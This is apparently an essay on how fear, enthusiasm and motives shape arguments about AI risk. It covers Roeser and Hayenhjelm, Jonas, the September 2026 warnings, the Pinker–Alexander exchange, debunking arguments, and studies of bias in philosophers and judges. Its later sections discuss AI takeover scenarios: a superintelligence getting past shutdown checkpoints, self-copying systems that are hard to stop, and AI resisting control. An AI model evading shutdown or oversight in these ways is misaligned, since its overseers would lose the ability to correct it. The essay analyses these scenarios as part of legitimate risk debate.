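Roeser (2021) applied her view to AI in a talk titled *Moral Emotions and the Promises and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. According to the abstract, she wanted "emotional-moral deliberation" about the role of AI in society, including which tasks people should keep for themselves. Her first reason was that emotions help people assess whether a use of AI is just, fair and respectful of dignity and autonomy. Her second was that human emotions "presumably by definition" outperform AI in ethical sensitivity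 and imagination, because these capacities depend on having a body and living among other people.

The second reason is weaker. Even if only a being with a body can be fully ethically sensitive, an AI system might still make fairer decisions about housing benefit than a tired official. People could test that by comparing decisions, but they couldn't settle it by defining ethical sensitivity. They might still want a human to decide because a human can be ashamed of a mistake and apologise for it, but that reason concerns responsibility rather than accuracy.

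### What Roeser's critics say

Hayenhjelm (2020), in *Are Moral Emotions Key to Informed Risk Decisions?*, accepts that emotions help people recognise wrongs that happen in front of them. Anyone who sees a baby left outdoors in the hot sun can see nearly everything that matters. But risks concern harms that have not happened yet, often to people nobody can identify, so an emotion can respond only to a description of the situation. Whoever writes that description largely decides what will seem important. The city's fraud software might provoke little feeling if described as "automated claims review", but outrage if described as "a machine that cuts off single mothers".

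She also doubts that anyone could tell accurate moral emotions from inaccurate ones. People can check whether a snake is poisonous, but one person may see cruelty where another sees justice, and their feelings may reflect what each already believed. Roeser says that reason and other emotions, such as compassion, should correct a first reaction. Hayenhjelm replies that without an independent standard of right and wrong, it is hard to know when a correction has succeeded.

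People can also know what matters without knowing what to do. Suppose a hospital could save 50 lives a year by letting an AI system study the records of patients who never agreed to it. Indignation shows that consent matters and compassion shows that the 50 lives do, but neither emotion settles which should take priority. To decide, the hospital needs a norm, such as a rule that it may use records without consent only if it removes the names. Hayenhjelm questions whether emotions could supply such a norm.

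Roeser (2020), in *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions*, answers that she never took emotions to be infallible. She argues that moral knowledge needs facts, logic and emotion, and that each has to be checked in its own way. People can't test a fact by logic alone, for example, or fully understand why agony is bad from logic and measurements. Emotions become less reliable in complicated cases, but so does reasoning. She also denies that emotions respond only to what is nearby, since people can extend compassion to strangers, though she admits this is especially difficult. She thinks people have to judge each case in detail and that no single moral principle could settle them all.

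Roeser would correct mistakes by consulting people with different experiences. She warns that agreement can be more dangerous than disagreement because it hides shared errors. This is a fair warning for a close-knit group of AI researchers who are all frightened or all excited. Hayenhjelm objects that one expert with good moral judgement could in principle do without the public's emotions, and argues that democracy is a better reason to include the public. Roeser grants the point in theory but doubts that anyone's judgement is that good in practice.

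Her reply rebuts the charge that emotions are useless for distant risks, but it doesn't show how to settle a dispute when both sides have listened carefully and still feel differently. One person may feel indignant that companies are gambling with everyone's lives, while another may feel indignant that cautious regulators are keeping cures from the sick. Roeser holds that there is a moral truth about such cases, but its existence doesn't help them find it.

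Both sides agree that moral emotions do not supply probabilities. Hayenhjelm notes that in Roeser's theory the probabilities must come from science. In the water company's table, indignation and compassion could therefore help fill in the column for badness, but not the one for credence. This limits what the theory can contribute to arguments about extinction, because hardly anyone denies that extinction would be terrible, and people mostly disagree about how likely it is.

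### Jonas and the heuristics of fear

In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, the philosopher Hans Jonas proposed a method he called the "heuristics of fear". By "heuristic" he meant a way of discovering something, not a mental shortcut. He thought people often learn what they value only when they see it under threat, so anyone planning a powerful new technology should begin by imagining the harm it could do. Since distant disasters don't frighten people by themselves, Jonas thought they also had a duty to work up the fear that such disasters deserve.

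For example, a company that wants to sell AI companions to children might first imagine a generation that never learned to make friends. Even if that never happens, imagining it shows the company that friendship is at stake, which it could easily miss if it started from sales figures or hours of use.

Jonas went further and held that bad forecasts should count for more than good ones. According to TheCollector, one of his reasons was that evolution proceeds by tiny steps, so no single mistake ruins everything, whereas modern technology takes a few huge steps. Another was that the promise of a better life can't justify risking everything.

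The obvious objection is that people can imagine almost any technology as ruinous. Someone could have predicted that the telephone would end friendship or that vaccines would poison a generation, and a society that always heeded the worst forecast would have had neither. People can imagine the absence of a technology as ruinous too. Roeser and Pesch cite Cass Sunstein's point that rejecting a technology also carries risks: a house can collapse, but without houses nobody would have shelter. Suppose superintelligent AI has a 2% chance of causing human extinction, and a future pandemic has a 3% chance of doing so unless such AI helps to stop it. Both forecasts are of extinction, so a rule that favours bad forecasts over good ones doesn't settle which to act on, and people need the probabilities to compare them.

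The method is easier to defend as a way of deciding what to investigate. Engineers could imagine the worst that a new AI system might do, look for a realistic path to it, and drop the scenario if they found none. They would use fear to decide which questions to ask first, and evidence to answer them. This gives up much of what Jonas wanted, because he thought people would often have to act on the largest dangers before they had the evidence.

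Jonas also thought it very unjust to laugh at alarmists afterwards because things had not turned out so badly. "The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming", he wrote, in a passage that the Claremont Review of Books quotes. He is right that a warning that works will look false, but so will one that was wrong all along. If governments restrict AI and no catastrophe follows, both sides will say this proves them right. It would help to know what the restrictions prevented, for example whether inspectors had found a dangerous fault in a model before its release.

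### When a fitting fear makes bad law

Even if fear of AI is fitting, it may lead people to do harm. The New Humanist essay argues that frightened democracies adopt emergency powers, and that the laws outlast the panic. Some researchers have proposed that governments monitor the computing power companies use to train advanced AI models. The investor Peter Thiel calls this a plan for totalitarianism. He has invested in AI companies, but the researchers also warned that their proposal could infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes.

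Fear can serve as an excuse even when nobody feels it. Emerick's *Oppressive Fear* discusses police officers who kill people of colour, and residents who shoot strangers at the door, and then say they feared for their lives. Some may have been afraid and others may only have wanted to assert their power, but a society that accepts the excuse protects both. A government could similarly cite the danger of runaway AI to justify searching its opponents' computers, even if no official believed in that danger.

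Emerick lists six ways to evaluate an emotion: what it motivates, whether it is fitting, what it helps people to know, what judgement it expresses, how pleasant it is, and whether it belongs to a just or unjust way of thinking. An emotion can do well by one of these measures and badly by another. Emerick thinks people can sometimes work to let go of a feeling over time, for instance by changing what they read. But a person who lets go of a fitting fear may stop paying attention to the danger, so it may be better to keep the fear and restrain how people act on it.

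The New Humanist essay recommends that AI laws come out of public debate, be limited in scope, and be open to challenge and reversible. These criteria apply to the law itself, whatever its supporters felt. However, a slow public process could come too late if the danger grows quickly. The essay praises much of the European Union's AI Act but criticises it for lacking an expiry date that would force a proper rethink. It also acknowledges that governments can fail to act, noting that industry lobbying helped defeat a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks that four in five Americans supported.

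Fear of AI can also exceed the evidence for it, as the case for one British bill shows. UnHerd (2026) reports that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, and called for controls to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI. Sobel said that the heads of AI companies put the chance of AI ending all human life at 10–25%. But at least one of their figures, Amodei's, was for something going "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which could include disasters that most people survive. A parliament deciding how much freedom to give up for safety needs to know which disaster the number refers to, although the difference doesn't make the bill oppressive or even mistaken.

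### Hope and enthusiasm

Hope, like fear, can be fitting or unfitting. It is fitting if something good might happen but isn't certain to. A patient who hopes that AI will help find a treatment for her illness before she dies may have good reason to, or may be relying on a company's advertisement. Her hope may also help her get through the year even if no treatment comes. Since a powerful technology can have both very good and very bad possible outcomes, a person can fittingly feel both hope and fear about the same AI system, as Clark says he does.

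Enthusiasm can also draw attention to things that numerical estimates leave out. Roeser and Pesch say that it can point to a technology's benefits, just as fear can point to its threats. A blind man may be delighted by an AI system that describes the street to him, because he can now walk alone to places where he used to need a companion. An estimate of the hours saved would leave out most of what he values about it. But his delight is not evidence that the system is safe to rely on near traffic.

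Roeser notes that experts' enthusiasm for their own technologies can bias them, as can their interest in funding and prestige. She suggests that they imagine themselves in the place of the technology's possible victims. Someone who only imagines victims could do the opposite and imagine the people who would go without a treatment if development stopped.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom told New Humanist that any path to a really great future must sooner or later pass through superintelligence. If he is right, never building it would mean giving up that future, a serious loss even to someone who fears AI. But even if humanity should eventually build superintelligence, it doesn't follow that anyone should build it soon.

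Enthusiasm can produce oppressive law too. A government excited about AI in medicine might let companies use everyone's health records without asking, and treat anyone who objects as an enemy of progress. Even if its hope for new cures were fitting, the patients would still have a legitimate complaint.

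## Do the motives of AI researchers and companies discredit what they say about risk?

People on both sides of the dispute over AI risk dismiss each other by pointing to motives. Someone who sells AI systems has a reason to be enthusiastic about them, and someone who became famous by warning against AI has a reason to stay afraid. Some of these accusations are probably true, but it is less clear what they show about how dangerous AI is.

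### Why an expert might look away

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, explains in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023) why he felt calm about AI for so long. He had read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which warns that people could lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves. Bengio understood the argument but "had not fully digested what it meant emotionally". He kept feeling good about his research, "somehow looking the other way".

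He also had arguments for staying calm. Human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened. When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures, but within a month or two it had impressed him, and GPT-4 then reasoned even better. He came to expect, with 90% confidence, that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years, and he signed an open letter urging caution about more powerful systems.

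Bengio found it painful to change his mind because he had to ask whether his life's work might do great harm. He writes that most people want to think of themselves as good, so they brush such thoughts aside or take comfort in reassuring arguments. He often thought of his grandchild, then 20 months old, and on some days wished he could stop thinking about the danger.

Bengio's account supports the charge that pride and career can keep an expert from worrying about AI risk. But it is one man's memory, and people who have changed their minds may exaggerate how blind they used to be. A critic could also use the account against his present view, since love for a grandchild is a motive too. Bengio accepts that he is probably still biased, and asks people on both sides to examine the feelings behind their certainty. But he says his estimate changed because two AI systems did better than he had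 expected, and his critics can examine those systems without considering his motives.

### How promotion produces excitement and dread

Companies also try to influence how other people feel about AI. In *AI hype, promotional culture, and affective capitalism*, Bourne (2024) argues that promoters stir up emotion because it helps make a technology valuable. Venture capital firms, which invest in young companies, can't know which ones will succeed, so they rely partly on belief and trust. They need other investors to believe too, and hold optimistic conferences to build excitement.

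Consumers then spread the excitement. Only a few people could use OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, and the hype about it soon faded. When OpenAI opened ChatGPT to everyone in 2022, users shared its successes and failures, and both kept people talking. Bourne draws on a theory that promoters detach a feeling from its original setting and attach it to a product. For example, an advertisement for an AI tutor might associate the tutor with the pride parents feel when a child first reads aloud.

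Promoters can use dread in the same way. Bourne describes how the technology industry has encouraged Western governments to fear losing an AI race to China. She also says that the industry switched from excitement to "a campaign of fear" in 2023. Investment in AI start-ups had fallen steeply, and two open letters followed. One called for a pause in developing the most powerful systems, and the other compared the risk of extinction from AI with the risks of pandemics and nuclear war.

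The timing is weak evidence of a campaign, because GPT-4 came out in the same month as the first letter and would explain the alarm just as well. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published the letter, and academics such as Bengio signed it. Bourne is more convincing about how feelings spread than about whether they are warranted. Companies can profit from warranted fear, as a burglar alarm company does when its customers live on streets with many burglaries.

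### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) reports that he had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage of development that gives large models most of their abilities. Coxon wrote on X that the companies were "gambling with our lives". He also said that AI developers sincerely think their technology might kill everyone before 2030, and that this was "not a marketing stunt".

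Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), reports that Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, then supported Coxon and put the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next decade above 10%. On 9 September Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that this estimate was "not unreasonable". The presenter responded "Wow" and "Oh my god". Ball adds that politicians were soon calling for hearings and for pauses in AI development.

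The warnings were not new. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had described the same danger in 2014. Ball suggests that Coxon's post may have been the final straw for people already uneasy about how fast AI was changing their lives.

Critics responded within days. Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, argued that people who blindly believed the warnings would miss real risks to the economy and society. Duncan examined the salvation stories and abusive experiments of the community where many of the warnings had originated, and argued that this history matters when its former members ask for the public's trust. Ball accused the industry of cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions ordinary people can't understand, and added that they now seemed to believe it.

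### Is a warning a sales pitch?

In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), who teaches communication at Boston College, makes the best-developed version of the marketing charge. He points out that OpenAI and Anthropic were both hoping to sell shares to the public at enormous valuations. Investors paying such prices want to hear that the technology is immensely powerful, and a warning that it could wipe out civilisation implies that it can also handle office tasks such as answering emails. Serazio accepts that the risks may be real, but he thinks warnings like Coxon's help to sell AI, "intentional or not".

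The newsletter Big Technology replied that the warnings threaten the companies' growth. Hearings and pauses could slow the companies just when they need to grow quickly to justify their valuations, and could spoil their share sales. It concluded that the warnings would be "a massive failure" as marketing. It added that people who speak out may still benefit from podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups, though this does not make the warnings wrong.

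Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and co-author of *AI 2027*, defends the warnings in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, citing a 2024 survey in which over half of 1,580 researchers gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. He also points to a 2013 debate in which Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, discussed the danger of superintelligence. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and Amodei did not work in technology.

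The 2013 debate is strong evidence that Amodei did not invent his fear to sell a product, although he could still emphasise it more now that it is useful. Alexander's claim about outsiders is less clear-cut than he suggests, because he counts Hinton among people unaffiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until he left in 2023 to speak more freely.

The argument about growth also overlooks that a single company could gain from rules that hurt its rivals more, even though a pause would hurt the whole industry. David Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking such rules. One way to investigate is to look at the rules a company lobbies for. If they would restrict the company at least as much as its smaller competitors, they are a poor way to capture the market.

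Even if the warnings increased sales, that would not show why anyone made them. A surgeon who honestly describes the dangers of an operation may also sound more skilled, but her patients still need to know the dangers.

### How a sincere person might become an alarmist

People may also exaggerate without meaning to. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween letter in The Batch, the computer scientist Andrew Ng tries to explain why well-informed people warn of human extinction. Some of his explanations are commercial. He says frightening claims can attract investors, lead governments to burden competitors, or create customers for businesses that help others comply with new rules.

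He also describes how people can gradually become more alarmed without being dishonest. Someone makes a mild remark about the dangers of AI and gets attention or praise, which encourages them to make a stronger one. They then feel obliged to stay consistent with what they have said. After several rounds, they may be far more alarmed than at the start without having learned anything new about AI.

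This is plausible, but Ng's only evidence is his own observations, and the same process could make a sceptic more dismissive. A professor applauded for calling one scenario science fiction may reject the next one with less thought. Ng declares his own loyalties to the AI community and to open-source software. He also admits that it is hard to guess why any particular person says something, and that he normally prefers to argue about what a policy would do. By that standard, the first half of his letter is little help in judging whether the dangers are real.

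### Pinker and Alexander

The psychologist Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander both say they value calm, rational argument, but their exchange in autumn 2026 soon became personal. Pinker had criticised people who worry about existential risk from AI for years. In a comment quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he accused them of "a bad epistemic habit" of starting with a couple of assumptions and building a long chain of reasoning by adding one dubious assumption after another.

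On 20 September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. He complained that Pinker had called people like him paranoid, and had made or promoted claims that they feared AI because they were male and that their "unconventional lifestyles" made them untrustworthy. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), arguing that formal debates reward clever put-downs and engage "the psychology of dominance". He apologised for any accidental offence but denied attacking Alexander personally, writing that attacking an idea should not be confused with attacking a person. He still called most of the catastrophe scenarios preposterous.

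Alexander replied that he had never proposed the debate as a way to find the truth. He thought Pinker's public writing was dishonourable and wanted to watch him squirm. But he then answered Pinker's arguments one by one. Pinker had argued, for example, that intelligence is not a single quantity that can keep increasing, because any system is good at some problems and bad at others. Alexander responded that each generation of GPT models had improved on the last at almost everything, including simple sums that Pinker had doubted they would master. He added that a cruise ship is bigger than a person, even though an object can be large in one dimension and small in another.

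Pinker had already admitted in his open letter, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them. He still rejected the predictions of doom. On 23 November he published a much longer rejoinder, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), which opens under the heading "Really? Really?", a taunt from Alexander's reply.

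Alexander was plainly angry, but his anger doesn't weaken his argument about AI progress, because anyone can check whether a newer model can do sums that an older one couldn't. Pinker's politeness doesn't make his theory of intelligence more likely to be true, either. His complaint about a "bad epistemic habit" is partly a criticism of an argument, though it sounds like psychology. Readers can check it by listing the assumptions in a scenario and deciding how probable each is. Knowing whether a man wrote the scenario wouldn't help them judge it.

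### What the two sides accuse each other of

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), first posted in December 2025, examined how guests on the Lex Fridman podcast argued about AI from 2018 to 2026. The study used three language models to break each guest's case into a conclusion and its premises, including unstated ones. It then compared optimists' arguments with pessimists' to find where they conflicted.

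Pessimists and optimists both sometimes gave psychological explanations for their opponents' views. Six pessimists said people were complacent or in denial about existential risk, in some cases because researchers found the danger too unsettling to think about clearly. Two optimists said decades of robot films had taught the public to be afraid. Another said the fear came from clever men who felt smarter machines threatened their status, and another compared belief in AI doom to a new religion.

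Such explanations were rare, making up 6 of 115 entries for pessimists and 4 of 101 for optimists in the study's catalogue. The table shows where the arguments about existential risk mostly conflicted. It counts only root disagreements, meaning those that would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else.

| Type of claim | Share of all claims in the arguments | Share of root disagreements |
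|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 29% | 40% |
| What will happen | 11% | 26% |
| What is true now | 39% | 19% |
| What is good or bad | 17% | 11% |
| What a word means | 5% | 4% |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements are about causes and forecasts. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, while Yampolskiy thinks there may be no second chance after a failure. To settle this, they would need evidence about how AI develops and how failures spread, and a theory of either man's personality would not help.

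Feelings may still have influenced the guests. They may affect long-range forecasts more than claims about the present, because people can't yet check the forecasts. Koçak and colleagues analysed what people said in public and make no claim about why they said it. Guests on a long, friendly podcast may also accuse their opponents of bad motives less often than people do on social media.

### From a suspicious cause to an unsupported belief

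Rejecting a claim only because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring shape while daydreaming about a snake biting its own tail. A daydream is not evidence about molecules, but chemists later confirmed the ring by other means. Similarly, a warning about AI could come from panic or greed and still be correct.

A debunking argument tries to avoid this fallacy. It aims to show that a belief is unsupported, and it needs three premises:

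1. A particular cause produced the belief.
2. That cause would have produced the belief whether or not it was true.
3. The person has no independent support for the belief.

Suppose a man has watched films about killer robots since childhood and is sure that AI will exterminate humanity. Studios would have made the same films even if AI were harmless, so if he can offer no other reason, he should be much less sure. But it doesn't follow that AI is safe. To find out whether he is wrong, he needs evidence that would be different if AI were harmless.

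The same reasoning applies to excitement and money.

| Belief | Suspected cause | Why the cause may be insensitive to the truth | Independent support that could remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will exterminate humanity | Fear from films | Studios would make the films anyway | Tests in which AI systems resist control |
| AI will soon cure most diseases | A researcher's excitement | She would enjoy the work even if cures were far off | Results of clinical trials |
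| Only large companies can build AI safely | A large company's profits | It would gain from excluding rivals anyway | Accident records of large and small companies |
| AI needs no new safety rules | An investor's shares | Rules could cut his profits anyway | Evidence that existing rules prevent accidents |

In practice, all three premises are hard to establish. As Ng admits, it is difficult to know why someone believes something, and a belief may have several causes. Bengio's career may have kept him calm, but so did the poor performance of the systems in his laboratory. Motives can also be sensitive to the truth. An airline has a financial interest in believing its aircraft are safe, but also in finding out if they are not. The third premise fails whenever someone has published a good argument, whatever led them to look for it.

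Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) offers a debunking explanation of fear about AI. It notes that people have long expected industrial technology to destroy civilisation, through nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation or global warming, and that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply". If a society produces such fears whatever the facts, that supports the second premise. But the article itself says that people should evaluate the reasoning behind each prediction separately. The historical record is also biased towards failed predictions, because if technology had killed everyone as predicted, nobody would be left to write about it.

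If every motive disqualified a speaker, there would be almost no one left to listen to about AI risk. Company staff have salaries to protect, campaigners have reputations, academics have grants, and members of the public may prefer not to think about extinction. A reader who dismissed all their opinions would be left with only the evidence and arguments.

### When a speaker's motive matters

Someone's motives matter when a listener has to take their word for something. If a salesman sets out an argument in full, the listener can check it. But if he says he has seen alarming test results that he can't share, the listener needs to know whether he would have said so even if it weren't true.

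Many warnings about AI rest at least partly on the speaker's word. Outsiders can't check the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report, for example, so they have to rely on METR's word. Big Technology calls estimates such as Hubinger's guesswork, and says that a percentage only makes them look mathematical. Ball complains that journalists hardly examined where the September warnings came from, and assumed that the people making the technology must know best. The complaint is fair, because skill at training AI models doesn't make someone good at forecasting extinction. Duncan's history of the community might also be a reason to trust its members' word less, but it can't show a mistake in an argument they have published.

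The effect of a motive on testimony can be calculated. Suppose an AI system sets patients' drug doses at a hospital. The hospital's manager thinks there is a 5% chance that the system has a dangerous fault, but she can't inspect the software herself. Out of 1,000 such systems, 50 would be faulty and 950 sound. An independent inspector, a consultancy that sells repairs, and the system's maker each either warn her of a fault or say there is none.

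| Who speaks | Warns about faulty systems | Warns about sound systems | Chance of a fault after a warning | Chance of a fault after reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector | 30 of 50 | 190 of 950 | 14% | 3% |
| Consultancy | 30 of 50 | 475 of 950 | 6% | 4% |
| Maker | 10 of 50 | 19 of 950 | 34% | 4% |

The inspector warns about 60% of faulty systems and 20% of sound ones, so his warning is three times as likely if the fault is real. It therefore raises the manager's odds of a fault from 1 to 19 to 3 to 19, or about 14%. The consultancy also warns about 60% of faulty systems, but it warns about half of the sound ones too, because it earns money either way. Its warning is only 1.2 times as likely if the fault is real, which gives odds of 1.2 to 19, or about 6%.

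The consultancy's motive makes its warning weak evidence of a fault, but the warning is not evidence that the system is sound. The maker has the opposite motive and rarely admits a problem, so its warning should worry the manager more than the inspector's. Its reassurance barely changes her estimate. Serazio and Big Technology in effect disagree about whether an AI company that warns of catastrophe is more like the consultancy or the maker. Nobody can settle this by counting past cases, as the manager could, because there is no record of how often warnings of human extinction have been right.

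Several warnings may be no stronger than one if they rely on the same evidence. If a second, equally reliable inspector ran his own tests and also found a fault, the manager's estimate should rise from 14% to about 32%. If the second inspector had only read the first one's report, the estimate should stay at 14%. Coxon and Hubinger worked at the same company and may have relied on much of the same evidence, so their two warnings probably count for less than two independent ones.

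People with the same estimate of a risk may also disagree about what it is cautious to say. Bengio recalls that in 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at 10% and thought it conservative to play the possibility down. His colleague Leo Szilard thought it conservative to assume it would happen and take precautions. A listener could have mistaken Fermi for complacent and Szilard for an alarmist, even if they had agreed on the odds.

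### What a costly resignation adds

Alexander says Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in company shares when he resigned. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million. Few people would give up that much money to say something they didn't believe. Someone who has given up shares also has little reason to push up their price. Fame and job offers may make up for some of the loss, but a researcher can't count on them before resigning.

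However, a sincere warning is informative only if the person giving it can tell faulty systems from sound ones. Suppose an employee of the consultancy resigns, gives up his bonus and repeats the warning about the hospital's system. The manager can now be fairly confident that he means it. If sincere employees are as good at finding faults as the inspector, her estimate should rise from 6% to 14%. It should go no higher, because his sacrifice is evidence of his honesty, not his skill. If sincere employees are just as likely to worry about a sound system as a faulty one, her estimate should return to 5%, where it was before anyone warned her.

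Coxon's claim that his colleagues earnestly believed AI could kill everyone deserves more trust than his claim that they were right. He was in a good position to know what they believed, and his resignation makes his report more credible. His work on pretraining would have given him a close view of how quickly models were improving, but less insight into whether people could control a superintelligence.

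Resignations also give the public a skewed sample of researchers' views, because a researcher who quits in alarm may appear on television, while a colleague who saw the same evidence and kept working does not. But staying is weak evidence that a researcher is unworried, because companies pay people to stay, and Hubinger was working at Anthropic when he gave his estimate. Some employees may believe that dangerous AI is coming anyway and that careful people should build it, a belief that is also convenient for anyone who wants to keep the job. A resignation would be stronger evidence of danger if the researcher also published something outsiders could check, such as test results or a forecast for the next year.

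## Can a philosophical assessment of AI set hype, fear and enthusiasm aside?

Philosophers have some hope of assessing AI without relying on anyone's fear or excitement, including their own, because readers can check an argument that is set out in full. But someone still has to judge whether the premises are true, and experiments suggest that training does little to protect such judgements from irrelevant influences.

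### The case for bracketing

An argument is valid if its premises can't all be true while its conclusion is false. Suppose someone argues that any AI system that can copy itself is hard to shut down, that a certain system can copy itself, and that this system is therefore hard to shut down. The argument is valid whether or not its author was afraid. Its premises may still be false, but a programmer can test whether the system copies itself, and a security specialist can look for self-copying programs that people stopped easily. If she finds one, the first premise is false and the argument fails, whatever its author felt.

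Writing out an argument also exposes assumptions that a mood might hide. An anxious reader may readily accept the argument that AI gets more powerful every month, so people are losing control of it. To make the argument valid, he has to add the premise that people lose control of anything that keeps getting more powerful. He may well doubt that premise once he sees it, because jet engines became both more powerful and more reliable.

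Swoboda and colleagues apply this method to three popular arguments against focusing on existential risk from AI, by which they mainly mean human extinction. One, the Distraction Argument, is that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Another, the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, is that people will have several chances to stop a dangerous superintelligence, for example by not building it, keeping it away from weapons or switching it off. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence could probably get round the later checkpoints, and that not building one would require people to recognise the danger in time and cooperate. No leading AI company joined the six-month pause that campaigners called for in 2023.

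Their third target, the Argument from Human Frailty, traces the danger to human failings such as carelessness, ignorance and malice. In simplified form it runs:

1. AI poses an existential risk only if human failings play a part.
2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing those failings.
3. So people can reduce the risk by reducing those failings (from 1 and 2).
4. People have other good reasons to reduce those failings.
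5. If 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to spend much on scenarios such as an AI takeover.
6. So there is little need to spend much on such scenarios (from 3, 4 and 5).

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise. Premise 4 is hard to deny, since careless engineers do harm with or without AI.

Premise 1 is less secure. Several research teams might each act sensibly and still make discoveries that are dangerous only in combination. A defender could count the failure to foresee the combination as a human failing, but by that standard almost every accident with any technology involves one, and premise 1 becomes true but uninformative.

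Premise 2 is plausible if "reduce" means "reduce somewhat", but people may be unable to overcome their failings well enough to make AI safe. Swoboda and colleagues point out that leading experts such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree so widely about the risk that at least one side must be fundamentally wrong.

They find premise 5 unconvincing. People may need to study takeover scenarios to learn which failings matter most, and they could work on both problems at once. The premise also assumes too quickly that reducing a risk reduces it enough. For example, mountain roads still need barriers even though better driving lessons prevent crashes.

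Risto Uuk, one of the paper's seven authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 call for a pause. Readers can check premise 5 without considering his affiliation. It might matter more to how the team chose and worded the arguments, because the team reconstructed them from interviews and opinion pieces and did not try to match any one critic's view exactly. A sceptic who thinks the reconstruction is too weak can write a stronger one.

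Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, start from a less neutral position. They sort sceptics' arguments by "the type of mistaken thinking involved" and promise to "implicitly reveal the motivations of these critics", though they later say they can't in good faith comment on whether any sceptic has an ulterior motive. Many of their replies address the arguments, but a reader who doesn't already agree with them has little reason to accept their labels for the sceptics' mistakes.

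### Experiments on philosophers

*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) reported that the order in which philosophers read moral puzzles affected their judgements about as much as it affected other people's. A second study by the same researchers, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), gave philosophers a better chance to resist this effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

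Participants read two stories in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In one, someone diverts it onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person instead. In the other, someone stops it by pushing a hiker into its path or by dropping a person through a trapdoor. Participants rated each act from extremely good to extremely bad. When the sidetrack story came first, 24% gave it the same rating as the pushing story, compared with 45% when it came second. With the trapdoor story, the figures were 46% and 70%. The order does not change what happens in the stories, so it should not have affected a considered view of whether the acts differ morally.

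The researchers also tested the effect of wording. In one scenario, a disease will kill 800 people unless officials act. The officials can save 200 for certain, or take a gamble with a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and a three-in-four chance of saving no one. Other participants read the same options described by how many people would die. The table combines this scenario with a similar one about a nuclear accident, and covers only the first scenario each person read.

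| Who chose the gamble | Options described by deaths | Options described by lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 79% | 32% |
| Other academics | 83% | 43% |

Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half of the participants to think about arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants spent about twice as long on the boxcar stories, but order and wording affected them as much as the other participants. Philosophers who said they were experts on these problems, or had held stable views on them, were no less affected. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, the share who rated the two boxcar stories the same rose from 26% to 56% when the sidetrack story came second. This change was bigger than among other philosophers, though the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

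Some of the first study's results did not recur. In 2012, the order of the stories also affected how many philosophers endorsed the general principle that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect, but the second study found no such effect. The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that people may read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the effect of wording more reasonable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that this explains their results, because experts presumably knew that the numbers were exact. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, other researchers have since confirmed the main findings.

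Schwitzgebel and Cushman describe an experiment by Tobia, Chapman and Stich that comes closer to testing the influence of emotion than studies of order and wording do. The smell of a cleaning product influenced philosophers' moral judgements about as much as other people's, though in the opposite direction.

Philosophers may still be better at checking whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Other studies found that they did better than comparison groups on simple maths problems with tempting wrong answers, and that philosophy graduate students were better at evaluating arguments and evidence. If so, their training may help more with judging the logic of an argument about AI than with judging whether its premises are true.

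### Judges and the litigants they like

Judges also have to set feelings aside, and in the United States they swear to do so. In *Heart Versus Head*, Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie (2015) tested whether they can. About 1,800 judges from the United States and Canada decided hypothetical cases at training events, without knowing what the researchers were studying. Each judge read one version of a case. The versions posed the same legal question but differed in how likeable the litigant was.

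| Ruling | More sympathetic version | Less sympathetic version |
|---|---|---|
| Pasting a false visa into a real passport is forgery of an identity card | 44% (father trying to pay for his daughter's liver transplant) | 60% (drug cartel's hired killer) |
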